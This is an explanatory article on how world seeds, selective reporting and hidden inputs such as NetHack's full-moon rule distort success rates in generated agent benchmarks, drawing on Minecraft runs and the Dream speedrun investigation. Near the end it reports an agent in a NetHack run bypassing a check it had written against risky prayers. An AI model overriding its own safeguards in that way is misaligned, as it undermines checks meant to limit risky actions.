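# Separating capability from lucky world seeds in procedurally generated agent benchmarks

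## What a world seed is and how it changes an agent's score

A procedurally generated agent benchmark tests whether an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, can reach a goal in a game-like world that another program builds from a random number called the world seed. Researchers use generated worlds because an agent that gets the same map every time can score well by memorising a sequence of moves, which wouldn't work on a new map. But some seeds put wood, shelter or an exit next to the starting point and others put them far away, so an agent's success rate depends on both its skill and how easy its worlds were.

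### From seed to score

The generator, the part of the program that builds the world, makes a long series of small choices, such as where a lake ends or which cave holds iron. For each choice it takes the next number from a pseudo-random sequence. *What is seeding?*, by the developers of the dungeon game Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup (DCSS), compares this sequence to a code book. Its entries look random, but the same seed always yields the same book, and a generator that reads the book by the same rules always builds the same dungeon. Minecraft works this way too. Zucconi's *The World Generation of Minecraft* describes the game's algorithms as both random and deterministic, which is why a player can recreate a world from its seed alone if the game version is the same. Minecraft has 2^64 possible world seeds, or about 18.4 quintillion, according to Minecraft Wiki's *Seed (level generation)*, and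 a benchmark uses a tiny sample of them.

The agent then starts at its spawn, which is a particular position and state, including its health and an inventory that is often empty. A run is one attempt, from the spawn until the agent succeeds, dies or reaches its budget, which is a cap on steps or game time. A success criterion determines whether a run is successful, and the simplest score is the fraction of successful runs.

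Minecraft is the first of four example environments. An agent gathers materials in a three-dimensional world of blocks and makes tools that let it reach rarer materials, such as diamonds deep underground. In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on language models one hour of game time (72,000 game ticks) in each of ten saved worlds, seeds 100 to 109, and scored 22 milestones on the way to activating a portal near the end of the game. Agents respawned after death, so each run lasted until the hour ran out. The researchers also adjusted five of the ten spawns before saving the worlds, moving the agent inland from a shore or down from the top of a tree. Researchers can therefore partly choose the starting point in a benchmark, even when the terrain comes straight from the seed.

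In NetHack, an agent descends through more than fifty generated dungeon levels, takes an amulet from the bottom and tries to escape with it. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) asks researchers to report the average game score over 1,000 runs on randomly sampled seeds that the agent has not seen.

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which an agent looks for food and water, shelters from monsters and builds tools. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, Hafner (2021) generates a new world of 64 × 64 cells for each run, ends the run after at most 10,000 steps, and records which of 22 achievements the agent unlocked.

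Procgen is a set of sixteen video games in which an agent reads the screen and steers past hazards or towards rewards. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) let the generator set each level's layout and artwork, and where and when other characters appear. They believe more than 99% of the levels are solvable, but warn that the difficulty of individual levels "has high variance", even within a single difficulty setting.

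### Four things that papers call a seed

The word "seed" is ambiguous because an agent experiment has several sources of randomness, including world generation, and researchers use the word for all of them.

A game may also draw random numbers during play to settle whether a blow lands or where a cow wanders. StephenOman (2025) changed the NetHack environment's code to separate these events from the map, adding a seed used only for level generation. The program switches to a dedicated number sequence each time it builds a level and switches back afterwards, so a tester can keep the dungeon constant while combat varies from run to run. In Crafter, a single integer, derived from an initial seed and the number of the run, determines both the terrain and the creatures' behaviour. In Procgen, the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Even in its game Chaser, where enemies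 appear to move at random, their moves depend on the level seed.

When play and level building draw on the same random sequence, a seed can fail to identify a single world. DCSS worked this way before version 0.23, so any different action by the player could lead to a completely different dungeon further down. Minecraft has a milder problem. *Some chunks in the same world seed seem to have different versions*, a confirmed and still unresolved report on the bug tracker of Mojang, the game's developer, describes pieces of terrain that differ between two worlds with the same seed, apparently depending on the order in which the game generates them. Starting every run from a saved copy of the world, as Yi and colleagues did, removes this difference for any terrain already in the copy.

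The model that drives the agent adds its own randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and usually draws each token from a probability distribution. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) traces how a single different token can lead to a different tool call and then a different course of action. A sampling seed can make the draws repeatable when the model, its input and the computing environment are all the same. These conditions usually do not hold on a commercial service, because its servers process requests in changing batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic. The experiments in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) passed a seed to the model provider with every query, but the answers still varied at a fixed seed. Turning sampling off does not solve the problem either. *On Randomness in Agentic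 Evals* (2026) found that scores differed between identical repeats even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable token. For one combination of model and agent software, scores varied more at temperature 0 than at 0.6.

Finally, a training seed fixes the randomness in one training run of an agent that learns by trial and reward. A different seed produces a different copy of the agent. When Cobbe and colleagues plot a mean "across 4 seeds", they mean four trained copies, each of which played a great many levels. *Video Game Level Design as a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2025) uses "seed" in both senses, with 50 "evaluation seeds" for the maps and a separate set of "training seeds" for the agents. A result "averaged over five seeds" might therefore come from five worlds or five thousand, and a reader has to find out which before judging how much luck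 could have affected it.

### The per-world success rate

Suppose an agent plays world *s* repeatedly with the same spawn, budget and success criterion. In-game events and the model's sampling differ between runs, so the agent succeeds in some and fails in others. The per-world success rate, *p_s*, is the long-run fraction of runs that succeed.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define the same quantity for any task that an agent can attempt repeatedly. They stress that this probability is fixed, though generally unknown, and that only the outcome varies between attempts. The probability depends on both the agent and the task. For example, a world with a diamond in an open cave is easy for an agent that can make an iron pickaxe and hopeless for one that cannot.

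The randomness that *p_s* averages over depends on the game. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the level seed as a "context" that stays constant throughout a run, and assume that any randomness in the game's events is drawn afresh each run. Under that convention, *p_s* can take any value from 0 to 1. In Procgen, by contrast, an agent that always makes the same move in the same situation repeats its run of a level exactly, so its *p_s* for that level is either 0 or 1. Repeating its runs yields no new information, and all the uncertainty comes from the choice of levels.

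A benchmark that gives *W* worlds equal weight reports an estimate of

(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p_W*) / *W*,

the average over the worlds it used. Most readers want something else, namely the average over all the worlds that the generator could have produced, weighted by how often it would produce them. Kirk and colleagues define an agent's expected performance in this second way. The two figures agree only as far as the chosen worlds resemble the rest.

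A lucky world can raise some scores more than it would raise a plain average. Hafner combines Crafter's 22 success rates with a geometric mean, arguing that collecting a diamond 1% of the time instead of never is a meaningful improvement. Under this formula, a rise from 0% to 1% on one achievement adds about thirteen times as much to the logarithm of the score as a rise from 90% to 95%. Hafner's standard test allows one million steps, which is only 100 runs if each lasts the full 10,000 steps, so one lucky world could account for the whole 1%.

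Even an exact average would leave out much of what a tester wants to know. Take two imaginary agents that both succeed in 13.5% of runs on randomly chosen worlds. Agent A has a 13.5% chance in every world. Agent B has a 90% chance in one world out of ten and a 5% chance in the other nine. Now allow each of them five independent runs in the same randomly chosen world, and ask how often at least one succeeds:

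- Agent A: 1 − 0.865⁵ ≈ 52%
- Agent B: 0.1 × (1 − 0.1⁵) + 0.9 × (1 − 0.95⁵) ≈ 30%

Retries help agent A a good deal but help agent B much less, because most of B's failures occur in worlds where it will probably fail again. The average also poorly predicts how agent B will do in any particular world, since its chance of success is never close to 13.5%. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a mean success rate does not show how success probabilities vary across tasks. The spread of *p_s* therefore describes a capability better than a single percentage does. It distinguishes an agent that can sometimes do the task in any world from one that can do it only in worlds that make it much easier.

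### Ten worlds and the luck of the draw

Agent B shows how badly a small test can go wrong. Its favourable worlds are rare easy worlds, uncommon worlds in which even a weak agent usually succeeds. Its true mean is

0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.135, or 13.5%.

Two thirds of that figure (0.09 out of 0.135) comes from the easy tenth of the worlds.

A tester now draws ten world seeds at random. The binomial formula gives the chance that exactly *k* of them are easy as C(10, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* worlds out of ten. With *k* easy worlds, the expected score is (0.90*k* + 0.05(10 − *k*)) / 10, which simplifies to 0.05 + 0.085*k*.

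| Easy worlds among the ten | Chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.9% | 5% |
| 1 | 38.7% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 19.4% | 22% |
| 3 or more | 7.0% | 30.5% or higher |

So the test has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of containing no easy world, in which case agent B will score around 5%. It has a 26% chance of containing two or more, with an expected score of 22% or higher. Two laboratories could test the same agent, each on ten randomly drawn worlds, and publish results that differ by a factor of four.

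More runs in the same worlds would not remove a difference in scores caused by the choice of worlds. A thousand runs in each of ten hard worlds would give a very precise score of 5% for those worlds, but that would still be the wrong score for the game as a whole. Milletarì and Kundu likewise point out that more attempts can make the average for a fixed benchmark as precise as one likes, while uncertainty about untested tasks remains.

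The 10% and 90% are invented, and a real generator's worlds will rarely fall into two neat groups. But ten is a realistic number of worlds. Yi and colleagues used ten in *EviCraft*, with five repetitions per world for each model and test condition.

### Whether easy worlds should count

Arguably, none of this is a defect. Human players sometimes get easy worlds too, and an agent that succeeds in one has still succeeded. Discarding these worlds would also introduce an error. A tester who did so would report 5% for agent B, which succeeds in 13.5% of randomly chosen worlds.

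*Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) describes a search for programs that control game characters, in which each candidate receives its lowest score over several seeds. One reason for the rule is that a seed may produce "a fortuitous initial configuration" and a very high score. Taking the minimum stops one lucky world from raising the result, but it measures the worst case and is very harsh when runs are pass-or-fail. An agent with a 90% chance of passing in each world, run once in each of ten worlds, would fail at least once 65% of the time and so receive a score of zero.

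The objection is correct that easy worlds belong in the average. The problem arises when their share of the test is unknown or differs from their share of the population that the result is supposed to describe. Agent B's 13.5% is a sound figure for a generator that makes one easy world in ten. A ten-world test with three easy worlds triples that share, and Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

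Some benchmarks disclose part of their mix of easy and hard worlds. *Agentick* (2026), a collection of 37 generated tasks, has four difficulty levels with 25 official seeds per task at each level. Average success for four representative agents falls from 54.8% on the easy level to 33.4% on medium, 21.5% on hard and 17.3% on expert. With equal numbers of worlds from each level, those agents would average 31.8%. If seven worlds in ten came from the easy level and one from each of the others, they would average 45.6%. Reporting each level separately prevents the mix of levels from affecting the scores, but it doesn't account for differences within a level. A difficulty label describes the generator's settings, and worlds with the same label can still differ widely in difficulty, as Cobbe and colleagues caution about Procgen.

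## What one successful run can show

Some of the best-known Minecraft results of 2026 come from a single run in a single world, so there is no average over worlds to report. Such a run can still be good evidence, but how good depends on the tester's claim.

### Four claims and the evidence they need

A tester may want to show that an agent can do a task at all, usually does it, does it reliably, or does it better than another agent. In the table, "usually" means in more than half of runs and "reliably" means in at least 90%, though other thresholds would also be reasonable. The counts assume that each run uses its own randomly drawn world and that the tester fixed the number of runs in advance.

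| Claim | Least evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| The agent can do the task | One verified success without outside help |
| It usually does the task | 6 successes in 6 runs |
| It does the task reliably | 36 successes in 36 runs |
| It does better than another agent | Many runs by both agents, in the same worlds |

The counts come from the 95% interval, the range of success rates that are plausible given a result. An agent with success rate *p* has a chance *p*ⁿ of succeeding in all of *n* runs. Setting this chance to 2.5% gives the lower end of the interval, 0.025 to the power 1/*n*, which is 54% for six straight successes and just over 90% for thirty-six. The upper end is 100%, because an agent that never fails would produce the same record. For one success in one attempt, the interval runs from 2.5% to 100%, so the agent could be one that succeeds once in forty tries or one that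 always succeeds.

A successful run does not always show that an agent has the relevant skill. If the task is short, an agent without that skill may finish it in a rare easy world, for example by opening a chest that happens to be near the spawn point and hold the right item. Reliability can mean either a high average success rate or success in every kind of world. Thirty-six successes in thirty-six worlds support the first, but there could still be an uncommon kind of world in which the agent always fails.

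Comparing agents takes the most data. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, and a tester runs each one once. There is a 50% chance that one will succeed and the other fail, which would make one agent look better even though their success rates are equal.

### The Gemini 4 run

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a single run in detail. The Google DeepMind researchers put four agents into a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty with the single goal of killing the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. Each agent controlled a player by writing short programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots that also reveals blocks hidden behind rock. The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

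Killing the dragon takes many steps in sequence. Players first build a portal out of obsidian, a rock that forms where water meets lava, and go through it to the Nether, a fiery second dimension. There they collect rods from blazes and pearls from Endermen, two kinds of monster. They grind the rods into powder and combine it with the pearls to make Eyes of Ender, which point the way to an underground stronghold and open a portal to the End, where the dragon lives.

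The team had some luck with its world. One agent found 55 blocks of lava in a village, and the team lit its Nether portal 1 hour and 42 minutes into the run. But that was 6% of the way through. Bringing blaze powder back from the Nether took more than six hours, and the fight in the End took nearly fourteen. Without the lava in the village, the team might have searched for longer, but the rules would have let it continue. The lava would have mattered far more under a tight time limit. Yi and colleagues allow one hour of game time in *EviCraft*, which would have ended this run 42 minutes before the team lit its portal.

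The rule on deaths probably mattered more than the lava. On average, one of the four players died every 2.7 minutes and came back each time. One drowned while carrying all twelve Eyes of Ender, and a teammate picked them up two and a half minutes before the game would have deleted them. The player that landed the final blow had 2.5 of its 20 health points left. If the first death had ended the run, the team would have failed. So the run supports the claim that this team can kill the dragon on Easy difficulty when its players can die and return, and the team can keep trying for more than a day.

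The evidence for that claim is strong. The server log records the kill, none of the programs used a server command, and the researchers did not intervene. The path to the dragon had thirteen dependent steps. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through each step, and only one try at each, would complete all thirteen once in 8,192 runs on average. Retries greatly improve those odds, but each step still needed working programs.

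The log also records how the team won. The dragon killed the players 69 times. About 21 hours in, one agent worked out that crystals on top of ten pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and that players could reach them by stacking dirt. The team destroyed all ten crystals over the next four hours and forty minutes, and killed the dragon 39 minutes later. The team seems much more likely to have won by finding and fixing its mistakes than by luck. But all of this happened in one run in one world, so it cannot show how often other teams would have thought of stacking dirt.

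Faldor and colleagues describe the run as the first launch they tried and say that one run cannot show how reliably the setup succeeds. Dent (2026) reported the result for Engadget under the headline *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*. The headline is true of that run, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the agents can reliably beat the game.

A large laboratory could afford to repeat the run. Faldor and colleagues put the cost of the players' model use up to the win at about $520 at introductory list prices. Thirty-six runs at that price would cost about $19,000, although failed runs might last longer and cost more.

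### Other attempts to finish the game

Faldor and colleagues cite two community projects that had also killed the dragon. In AI Bengineering's run of 15 September 2026, a single Claude Opus 5 agent played on Normal difficulty, where monsters do more damage than on Easy. It could call 37 high-level Minecraft tools, whereas Google's agents had to write their own. In Malde's project, a planning program and a model that selected actions played together on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most hostile monsters, in a fixed seed that speedrunners use.

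The dragon was killed in all three runs, but they support different claims and shouldn't be counted as three successes in three attempts at one task. Malde's run is evidence that the system can carry out the sequence of steps in a known world with few enemies. It is weak evidence about how the system would do in a random world, because people who race on a fixed seed generally pick one where the places they need are close together. The monsters in the Claude run were tougher than in Google's, but Claude's success was partly due to the people who designed the tools.

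Single failures are just as hard to interpret. In September 2026 the evaluation company Vals AI ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft for 141 hours. *Jeden Creeper wystarczył, by zatrzymać GPT-6 Astra* (Petryszyn, 2026) reports that the model built a blaze farm and collected six blaze rods and three ender pearls, which put it well on the way to the dragon. Then a creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest holding Astra's most valuable items. The blast also destroyed the bed it used as a respawn point, according to Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (2026). Astra got further than any other system Vals AI had tested, but it never recovered from the loss.

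Bad luck and poor play are difficult to separate here. Where a creeper turns up is partly chance, but putting everything in one chest was a decision, and it meant a single explosion destroyed far more. Google's team also lost valuable items, some to a fireball and some when a player burned to death carrying twelve blaze powder, but it had three other players who could help replace them.

No success in one attempt gives a 95% interval of 0% to 97.5% for the success rate. That overlaps almost completely with the 2.5% to 100% for Google's team, so the two results would not show that Gemini 4 plays Minecraft better than GPT-6 Astra even if the tests had used the same rules.

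### How selection produces a success

The interval from 2.5% to 100% assumes that the tester made one attempt and would have reported it whatever the result. If the tester made many attempts and reported only one, the interval doesn't apply.

An agent with a 2% success rate has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of failing fifty independent attempts in a row, so it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Viewers who see only a successful run cannot tell this agent from one that always wins. If they learn that it was the only success in fifty attempts, the plausible range for the agent's success rate narrows to between 0.05% and 10.6%.

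A tester can get the same effect by choosing the world instead of the run. Agent B from the previous section has a 90% chance in easy worlds and 5% elsewhere, or 13.5% overall. Suppose that the tester looks over ten random worlds, can recognise an easy one, and uses it if there is one. The chance that the ten include an easy world is 65%, and the chance of a success in the official run becomes

0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.60, or 60%.

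The agent is no better than before, and the tester can truthfully report that it succeeded at its first attempt.

Stopping after a success is harder to spot, because the tester may report every attempt and still give a misleading rate. Suppose a tester runs the 2% agent until it first succeeds, then publishes one success divided by the number of attempts. If the success comes on the first, second or third attempt, the published rate is 100%, 50% or 33%. If it takes more than 50 attempts, the rate is below 2%, but such rates can't fall far enough to balance the high ones. Averaged over many such experiments, the published rate is about 8%, four times the true figure. Fixing the number of runs beforehand removes this bias. A tester can stop at the first success instead, but has to say so and use a calculation that allows for it.

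Selection can also happen even if no tester does anything wrong. If fifty laboratories each gave an agent with a 2% success rate a single attempt, there would again be a 64% chance of at least one success. The lucky laboratory could honestly call it a first launch, while the other forty-nine would probably have little to announce. The statement by Faldor and colleagues that this was their first launch therefore rules out that they chose the best of several launches of their own, but readers still don't know how many similar projects elsewhere failed and went unmentioned.

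### Correcting for selection: the Dream investigation

A dispute among Minecraft players shows how to quantify these effects. Speedrunners try to finish the game as fast as possible, and in the random-seed category each attempt takes place in a new world. A fast time needs luck as well as skill, so the top leaderboard times come disproportionately from lucky runs. In 2020, viewers noticed that a popular speedrunner, Dream, seemed luckier than even this selection effect could explain.

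In *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), the Minecraft Speedrunning Team, which moderates the leaderboard, examined six consecutive livestreams from October 2020. The luck at issue came from random events during play that the world seed did not determine. Players can trade gold to creatures called piglins for a random item, and the chance of getting ender pearls is 4.73% (a weight of 20 out of 423 in the game's files). A blaze drops a rod half the time.

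| Event | Tries | Expected successes | Observed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piglin trade gives pearls | 262 | 12.4 (4.7%) | 42 (16.0%) |
| Blaze drops a rod | 305 | 152.5 (50%) | 211 (69.2%) |

Without correcting for selection, the binomial formula gives a probability of 5.65 × 10⁻¹², or 1 in 177 billion, for at least 42 pearl trades, and 8.79 × 10⁻¹² for at least 211 rods. The team treated the pearl figure as a starting point, because people had picked out these streams for their luck. Dot Esports mistakenly reported it as the team's final figure.

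The first correction was for when Dream stopped. He had stopped after a personal best, which is more likely to come during a lucky spell. Rather than model his actual decisions, the team assumed the worst case, an investigator who recalculates the odds after every trade and stops as soon as they are low enough. To find how often such a person would get a result as extreme as Dream's within 262 trades, the team calculated the probability of every possible number of successes after each trade. Whenever a count crossed the threshold, the team added its probability to a running total and removed it from later steps, so that no sequence counted twice. The result was 1.22 × 10⁻¹¹, about double the original figure.

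Next came the choice of streams. Dream had streamed this version of the game eleven times, and eleven streams contain 11 × 12 / 2 = 66 possible stretches of consecutive streams. If one stretch has a chance *p* of looking this lucky, the chance that at least one of *m* stretches does is at most

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ.

The 64% for fifty attempts comes from this formula. Overlapping stretches share some data, which can only make the true chance smaller. The team also used the formula to account for the choice of runner, assuming 1,000 players whose luck might have attracted the same attention.

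| Correction for pearls | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5.65 × 10⁻¹² |
| Worst-case stopping | 1.22 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Any of 66 stretches of streams | 8.04 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Any of 1,000 runners | 8.04 × 10⁻⁷ |

The team applied only the stopping correction to the blaze rods, which raised their probability to 4.72 × 10⁻¹¹. The investigators had looked at rods in these streams because of the pearls, so nobody had chosen the streams for their rods. The team then combined the two probabilities by Fisher's method, a standard way of merging independent tests, and got 1.47 × 10⁻¹⁵. Finally, it allowed for someone having checked many kinds of random event and kept the two most suspicious. Ten kinds give 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, so the team multiplied by 90 and got 1.33 × 10⁻¹³, or about 1 in 7.5 trillion. It meant this as an upper limit on the chance that luck like Dream's would turn up anywhere in the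 speedrunning community.

### The dispute over the corrections

Dream objected that the sample began where his luck looked odd and ended at his personal best. It left out five other streams and, he said, thousands of runs he had made off camera. The Minecraft Speedrunning Team answered that bad luck at other times would not make this luck any more likely. It said the analysis had to account for how many chances there had been for someone to notice a lucky streak, which the corrections already did.

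That answer works for drop rates but would not work for an AI agent. The team could read the true rates in the game's files, so it needed only the number of other streams. Nobody can look up an agent's true success rate, so the results of its other attempts are the main evidence about it, and the estimate has to include them.

Dream also commissioned a critique from an anonymous astrophysicist writing for Photoexcitation, who put the odds at about 1 in 10 million. The astrophysicist argued that players stop trading once they have enough pearls, so a series of trades tends to end on a success. The critique therefore proposed replacing the binomial distribution with a negative binomial, which describes how many tries it takes to reach a set number of successes. The team replied that pooling many series reduces all these stops to a single stop at the end. A commenter on the statistician Andrew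 Gelman's blog post about the report, also titled *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), made much the same point.

Photoexcitation's *Agreements with and Counterarguments to "Response of Critique of Dream Investigation Results"* (2021) accepted that the stops reduce to one, but still calculated a negative binomial probability of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the pearls, well above the team's 1.22 × 10⁻¹¹. This looks like a mistake. Getting the 42nd pearl trade by the 262nd attempt is the same event as getting at least 42 pearl trades in 262 attempts, so the binomial and negative binomial distributions must both give 5.65 × 10⁻¹². Allowing 262 failed trades in addition to the 42 successful ones, for a total of 304, gives 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

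The more serious disagreement was over how many possible investigations to allow for. The team's 66 stretches and 1,000 runners made 66,000 sets of streams that someone might have investigated, while the critique assumed a million sets and allowed for 37 kinds of random event instead of ten. Neither side could settle these numbers by calculation, because they depend on which streamers and events people would have checked. The team argued that most streamers would never have attracted this much scrutiny. Photoexcitation called that an excellent point and revised the odds to about 1 in 100 million.

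The two estimates still differed by a factor of 75,000, but both sides concluded that someone had almost certainly modified the drop rates. According to Kotaku Australia, Dream admitted in May 2021 that a disallowed modification had been active during about six of his streams, but said he hadn't known at the time.

The conclusion held despite such a large disagreement because the original odds were so extreme. Even after the corrections for stopping, streams and runners, the probability of the pearl results alone was below one in a million. A single success by an AI agent has nothing like this margin. An agent with a true success rate of 2% is more likely than not to succeed at least once in fifty attempts.

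### What a report must disclose

The investigators had to guess how many chances there had been for a lucky result. A laboratory can count its own attempts and write the number down. To let readers judge a successful run, its report should give:

- every attempt at the goal and its result, including trial runs, crashes and runs that someone abandoned
- the world seed and game version, how the tester chose the world, and whether anyone had explored it beforehand
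- the planned number of runs and the rule for stopping, with the date on which the tester settled them
- the difficulty, the spawn, the time limit and what happens after a death
- the model, its instructions and its tools, with any changes between attempts
- any human help, and any restart or return to an earlier save
- a log that lets other people check the success

Restarts belong on the list because going back to an earlier save can undo a disaster. Google's server saved the world every five minutes and restored the latest save after each of the run's six failures. A rollback of a few minutes could have rescued a player carrying twelve Eyes of Ender, though it could hardly explain a win that took 27 hours.

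Faldor and colleagues disclose the restarts, the difficulty, the instructions and the fact that this was their first launch, but not the world seed. With the seed, other testers could run weaker agents from the same spawn and find out how much the lava in the village helped.

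## Where luck enters a generated world

The lava in the Gemini 4 team's village is one example of luck from a generated world. A tester can find most other examples before any agent plays by working out what the task requires and which parts of the game supply it.

### Listing the sources

1. Write down everything the agent must obtain, reach or survive to complete the task.
2. For each entry, look up what supplies it in the game, how often that supply occurs, and whether there is a substitute.
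3. Search the game's code for every place where it draws a random number or reads something from outside the game, such as the clock.
4. Generate a few hundred worlds without an agent and measure how far each supply is from the spawn. Minecraft has a command that gives the position of the nearest structure of a chosen kind, so a script can do much of this.
5. Note what fixes each source of luck: the world seed, chance during the run, or something outside the game.

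For games like Minecraft and NetHack, the list will look something like this:

| Source of luck | What to check | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Spawn position and terrain | Distance to wood and food, water or cliffs in the way | Mostly the world seed |
| Structures and their loot | Distance to each kind, contents of chests | World seed |
| Resources | Depth, and number in a given volume of rock | World seed |
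| Random drops | Drop rates in the game's files | Chance during the run |
| Monsters | Fixed lairs, rules for new arrivals | Both |
| Starting character | Starting items and abilities | The tester, or a random draw |
| Hidden inputs | Clock, time zone, speed of the machine | Something outside the game |

Which remedy works depends on the last column. Testing on more worlds averages out luck from the world seed, and repeating runs averages out luck during the run. But a hidden input can affect every run on a given day in the same way, and neither remedy helps with that.

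### Terrain, structures and resources

By default, Minecraft places a new player at a random point within about ten blocks of the world's spawn point, so starts can differ slightly even between runs in the same world. The surroundings usually matter more. An agent needs wood for its first tools, which it can collect immediately if it starts in a forest. On a treeless island, it has to cross water first, which takes time and could drown it. Walking to distant resources also takes time. At about 4.3 blocks per second, a return trip to something 1,000 blocks away takes nearly eight minutes, or 13% of a one-hour run.

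Structures can let an agent skip whole stages of a task. Rhubarb (2025), in *The RSG speedrunning record is broken*, describes a run by the player Lowkey that began with a buried chest holding 17 iron ingots. An iron pickaxe, a bucket and a flint and steel take seven ingots in total, so the chest replaced all the mining and smelting normally needed to make them.

Some structures exist in every world and differ only in where they are. In one task from Küttler and colleagues, the agent must reach the Oracle, a character who appears in every game of NetHack. The Oracle can be anywhere from the fifth to the ninth dungeon level, so some agents have to survive four more levels than others. Every Minecraft world has strongholds, and the closest ring of them lies between 1,280 and 2,816 blocks from the centre of the map, a walk of five to eleven minutes for an agent that knows the way.

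Luck also affects the portal inside the stronghold, which has twelve slots for Eyes of Ender, each with a 10% chance of already being filled. About a third of worlds have at least two eyes in place, which saves the player a blaze rod. Lowkey's portal had one eye in place.

The density of a resource has a large effect on an agent's chance of finding it when time is short. Suppose an agent that digs at the right depth finds one diamond deposit per hour on average, and that its finds are independent of each other. Its chance of at least one find in an hour is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. With the same skill, its chance would be 86% in a world with twice as many deposits and 39% in a world with half as many.

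### Drops and monsters

Lowkey needed six blaze rods and got them from the first six blazes he killed. At the normal drop rate of 50%, the chance of this is 0.5⁶ = 0.015625, or about 1.6%, which Rhubarb mistakenly writes as 0.015625%. Collecting six rods takes twelve kills on average, and 7% of the time it takes eighteen or more. For an AI agent, poor drops waste time and also add fights, each of which is another chance to die.

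Monsters involve both kinds of luck. The world seed fixes where a blaze spawner is, while chance during the run determines which monsters appear at night. The agent's behavior also affects which monsters it meets. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* notes that human players often kill as few enemies as possible, because a character with a low experience level is less likely to meet dangerous ones. A tester who uses the number of dangerous monsters in a run as a measure of bad luck will therefore also be measuring some of the agent's decisions.

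Friendly animals can also be a source of luck. In another task by Küttler and colleagues, the agent earns its reward only if it reaches the stairs with its pet beside it. The game controls the pet, though the agent's behaviour influences where the pet goes.

### The starting character

In NetHack, the character's role sets its starting equipment and abilities. A Valkyrie is a tough fighter with a sword, whereas a Tourist has darts, a camera and very little skill in combat. Race and alignment help determine which monsters are hostile, and the character also affects how the game generates some dungeons.

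*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) found that every finalist agent's performance depended significantly on its starting role. Scores were often very heavy-tailed, with a few games ending with far higher scores than the rest. The winning agent had a median score of 5,300, but about 1 in 20 of its Valkyries passed 30,000. A test with twenty Valkyries would have a 64% chance of including at least one such game. Replacing a game at 5,300 with one of these would raise the average of the twenty by more than 1,200 points.

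To limit the effect of luck, the organisers of the NetHack Challenge controlled the race, role and random seed of each game. They ranked agents by how often they won and broke ties by median score, which a few exceptional games barely affect. A tester with fewer games could use one role throughout, but the result would apply only to that role.

### Hidden inputs and the full moon

In 2024, researchers Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk were working with a neural network that usually scored about 5,000 points in NetHack when its scores suddenly fell to about 3,000 and stayed there. They went back to older code, restored earlier versions of the supporting software and rebuilt the setup from scratch, but nothing helped. Cupiał then asked Jens Tuyls, who had created the model, and Tuyls replied that it was probably a full moon.

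NetHack calculates the phase of the moon from the computer's clock and changes some of its rules accordingly. According to NetHack Wiki's *Time*, a full moon adds one point to the character's base Luck, and the game displays the message "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." Luck is a hidden number that shifts the odds of many events. NetHack Wiki's *Luck* lists hitting monsters, getting good results from prayer, finding secret doors and disarming traps among them. In combat, the game adds Luck to a total that it compares with the roll of a twenty-sided die, so one extra point raises the chance of a hit by up to five percentage points.

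A full moon makes the game slightly easier on balance, although werecreatures are usually in their animal form and attempts to tame a dog at night can fail. The agent still lost 40% of its score.

This probably happened because the agent's training data did not include games under a full moon. The unfamiliar greeting may have disrupted its play, or the changed odds may have led it into situations it hadn't learned to handle. A tester could separate these explanations by showing the greeting in games with ordinary Luck and raising Luck in games without the greeting.

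Whichever is right, what counts as lucky depends on the agent. A tester who checked the rules for conditions that might hurt an agent would probably have skipped the full moon, because under them it is good luck.

This could easily distort a comparison. NetHack divides the lunar month into eight phases of three or four days, so about one day in eight counts as a full moon. If a laboratory tests an old agent on one random day and a new agent on another, there is a 22% chance (2 × 1/8 × 7/8) that exactly one test falls under a full moon. With agents like this one, the laboratory might then see a 2,000-point change that had nothing to do with its work.

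NetHack takes away a point of Luck on Friday the 13th, and a character with negative Luck cannot pray safely. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) shows how much a prayer can matter in two NetHack runs by Claude Opus 5.5. The agent had written a program that refused risky prayers. In the earlier run, the agent bypassed this check, prayed with 3 of its 18 hit points left, and died with a score of 576. In the later run, it waited until the program allowed a prayer, at 8 of 94 hit points. The prayer healed it completely, and it scored 25,822. On Friday the 13th, the second prayer could also have failed unless the program took Luck into account.

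The time of day also matters, because undead monsters do twice as much damage between midnight and one o'clock on the clock of the machine running the game. Two servers in different time zones can therefore run the same dungeon under different rules. NetHack checks the date only when a game starts or resumes from a save, so a run that begins on an ordinary day can come under the full moon's effects partway through if someone restores it later. Setting the clock to the same ordinary date and hour before every start and restore removes most of these differences.

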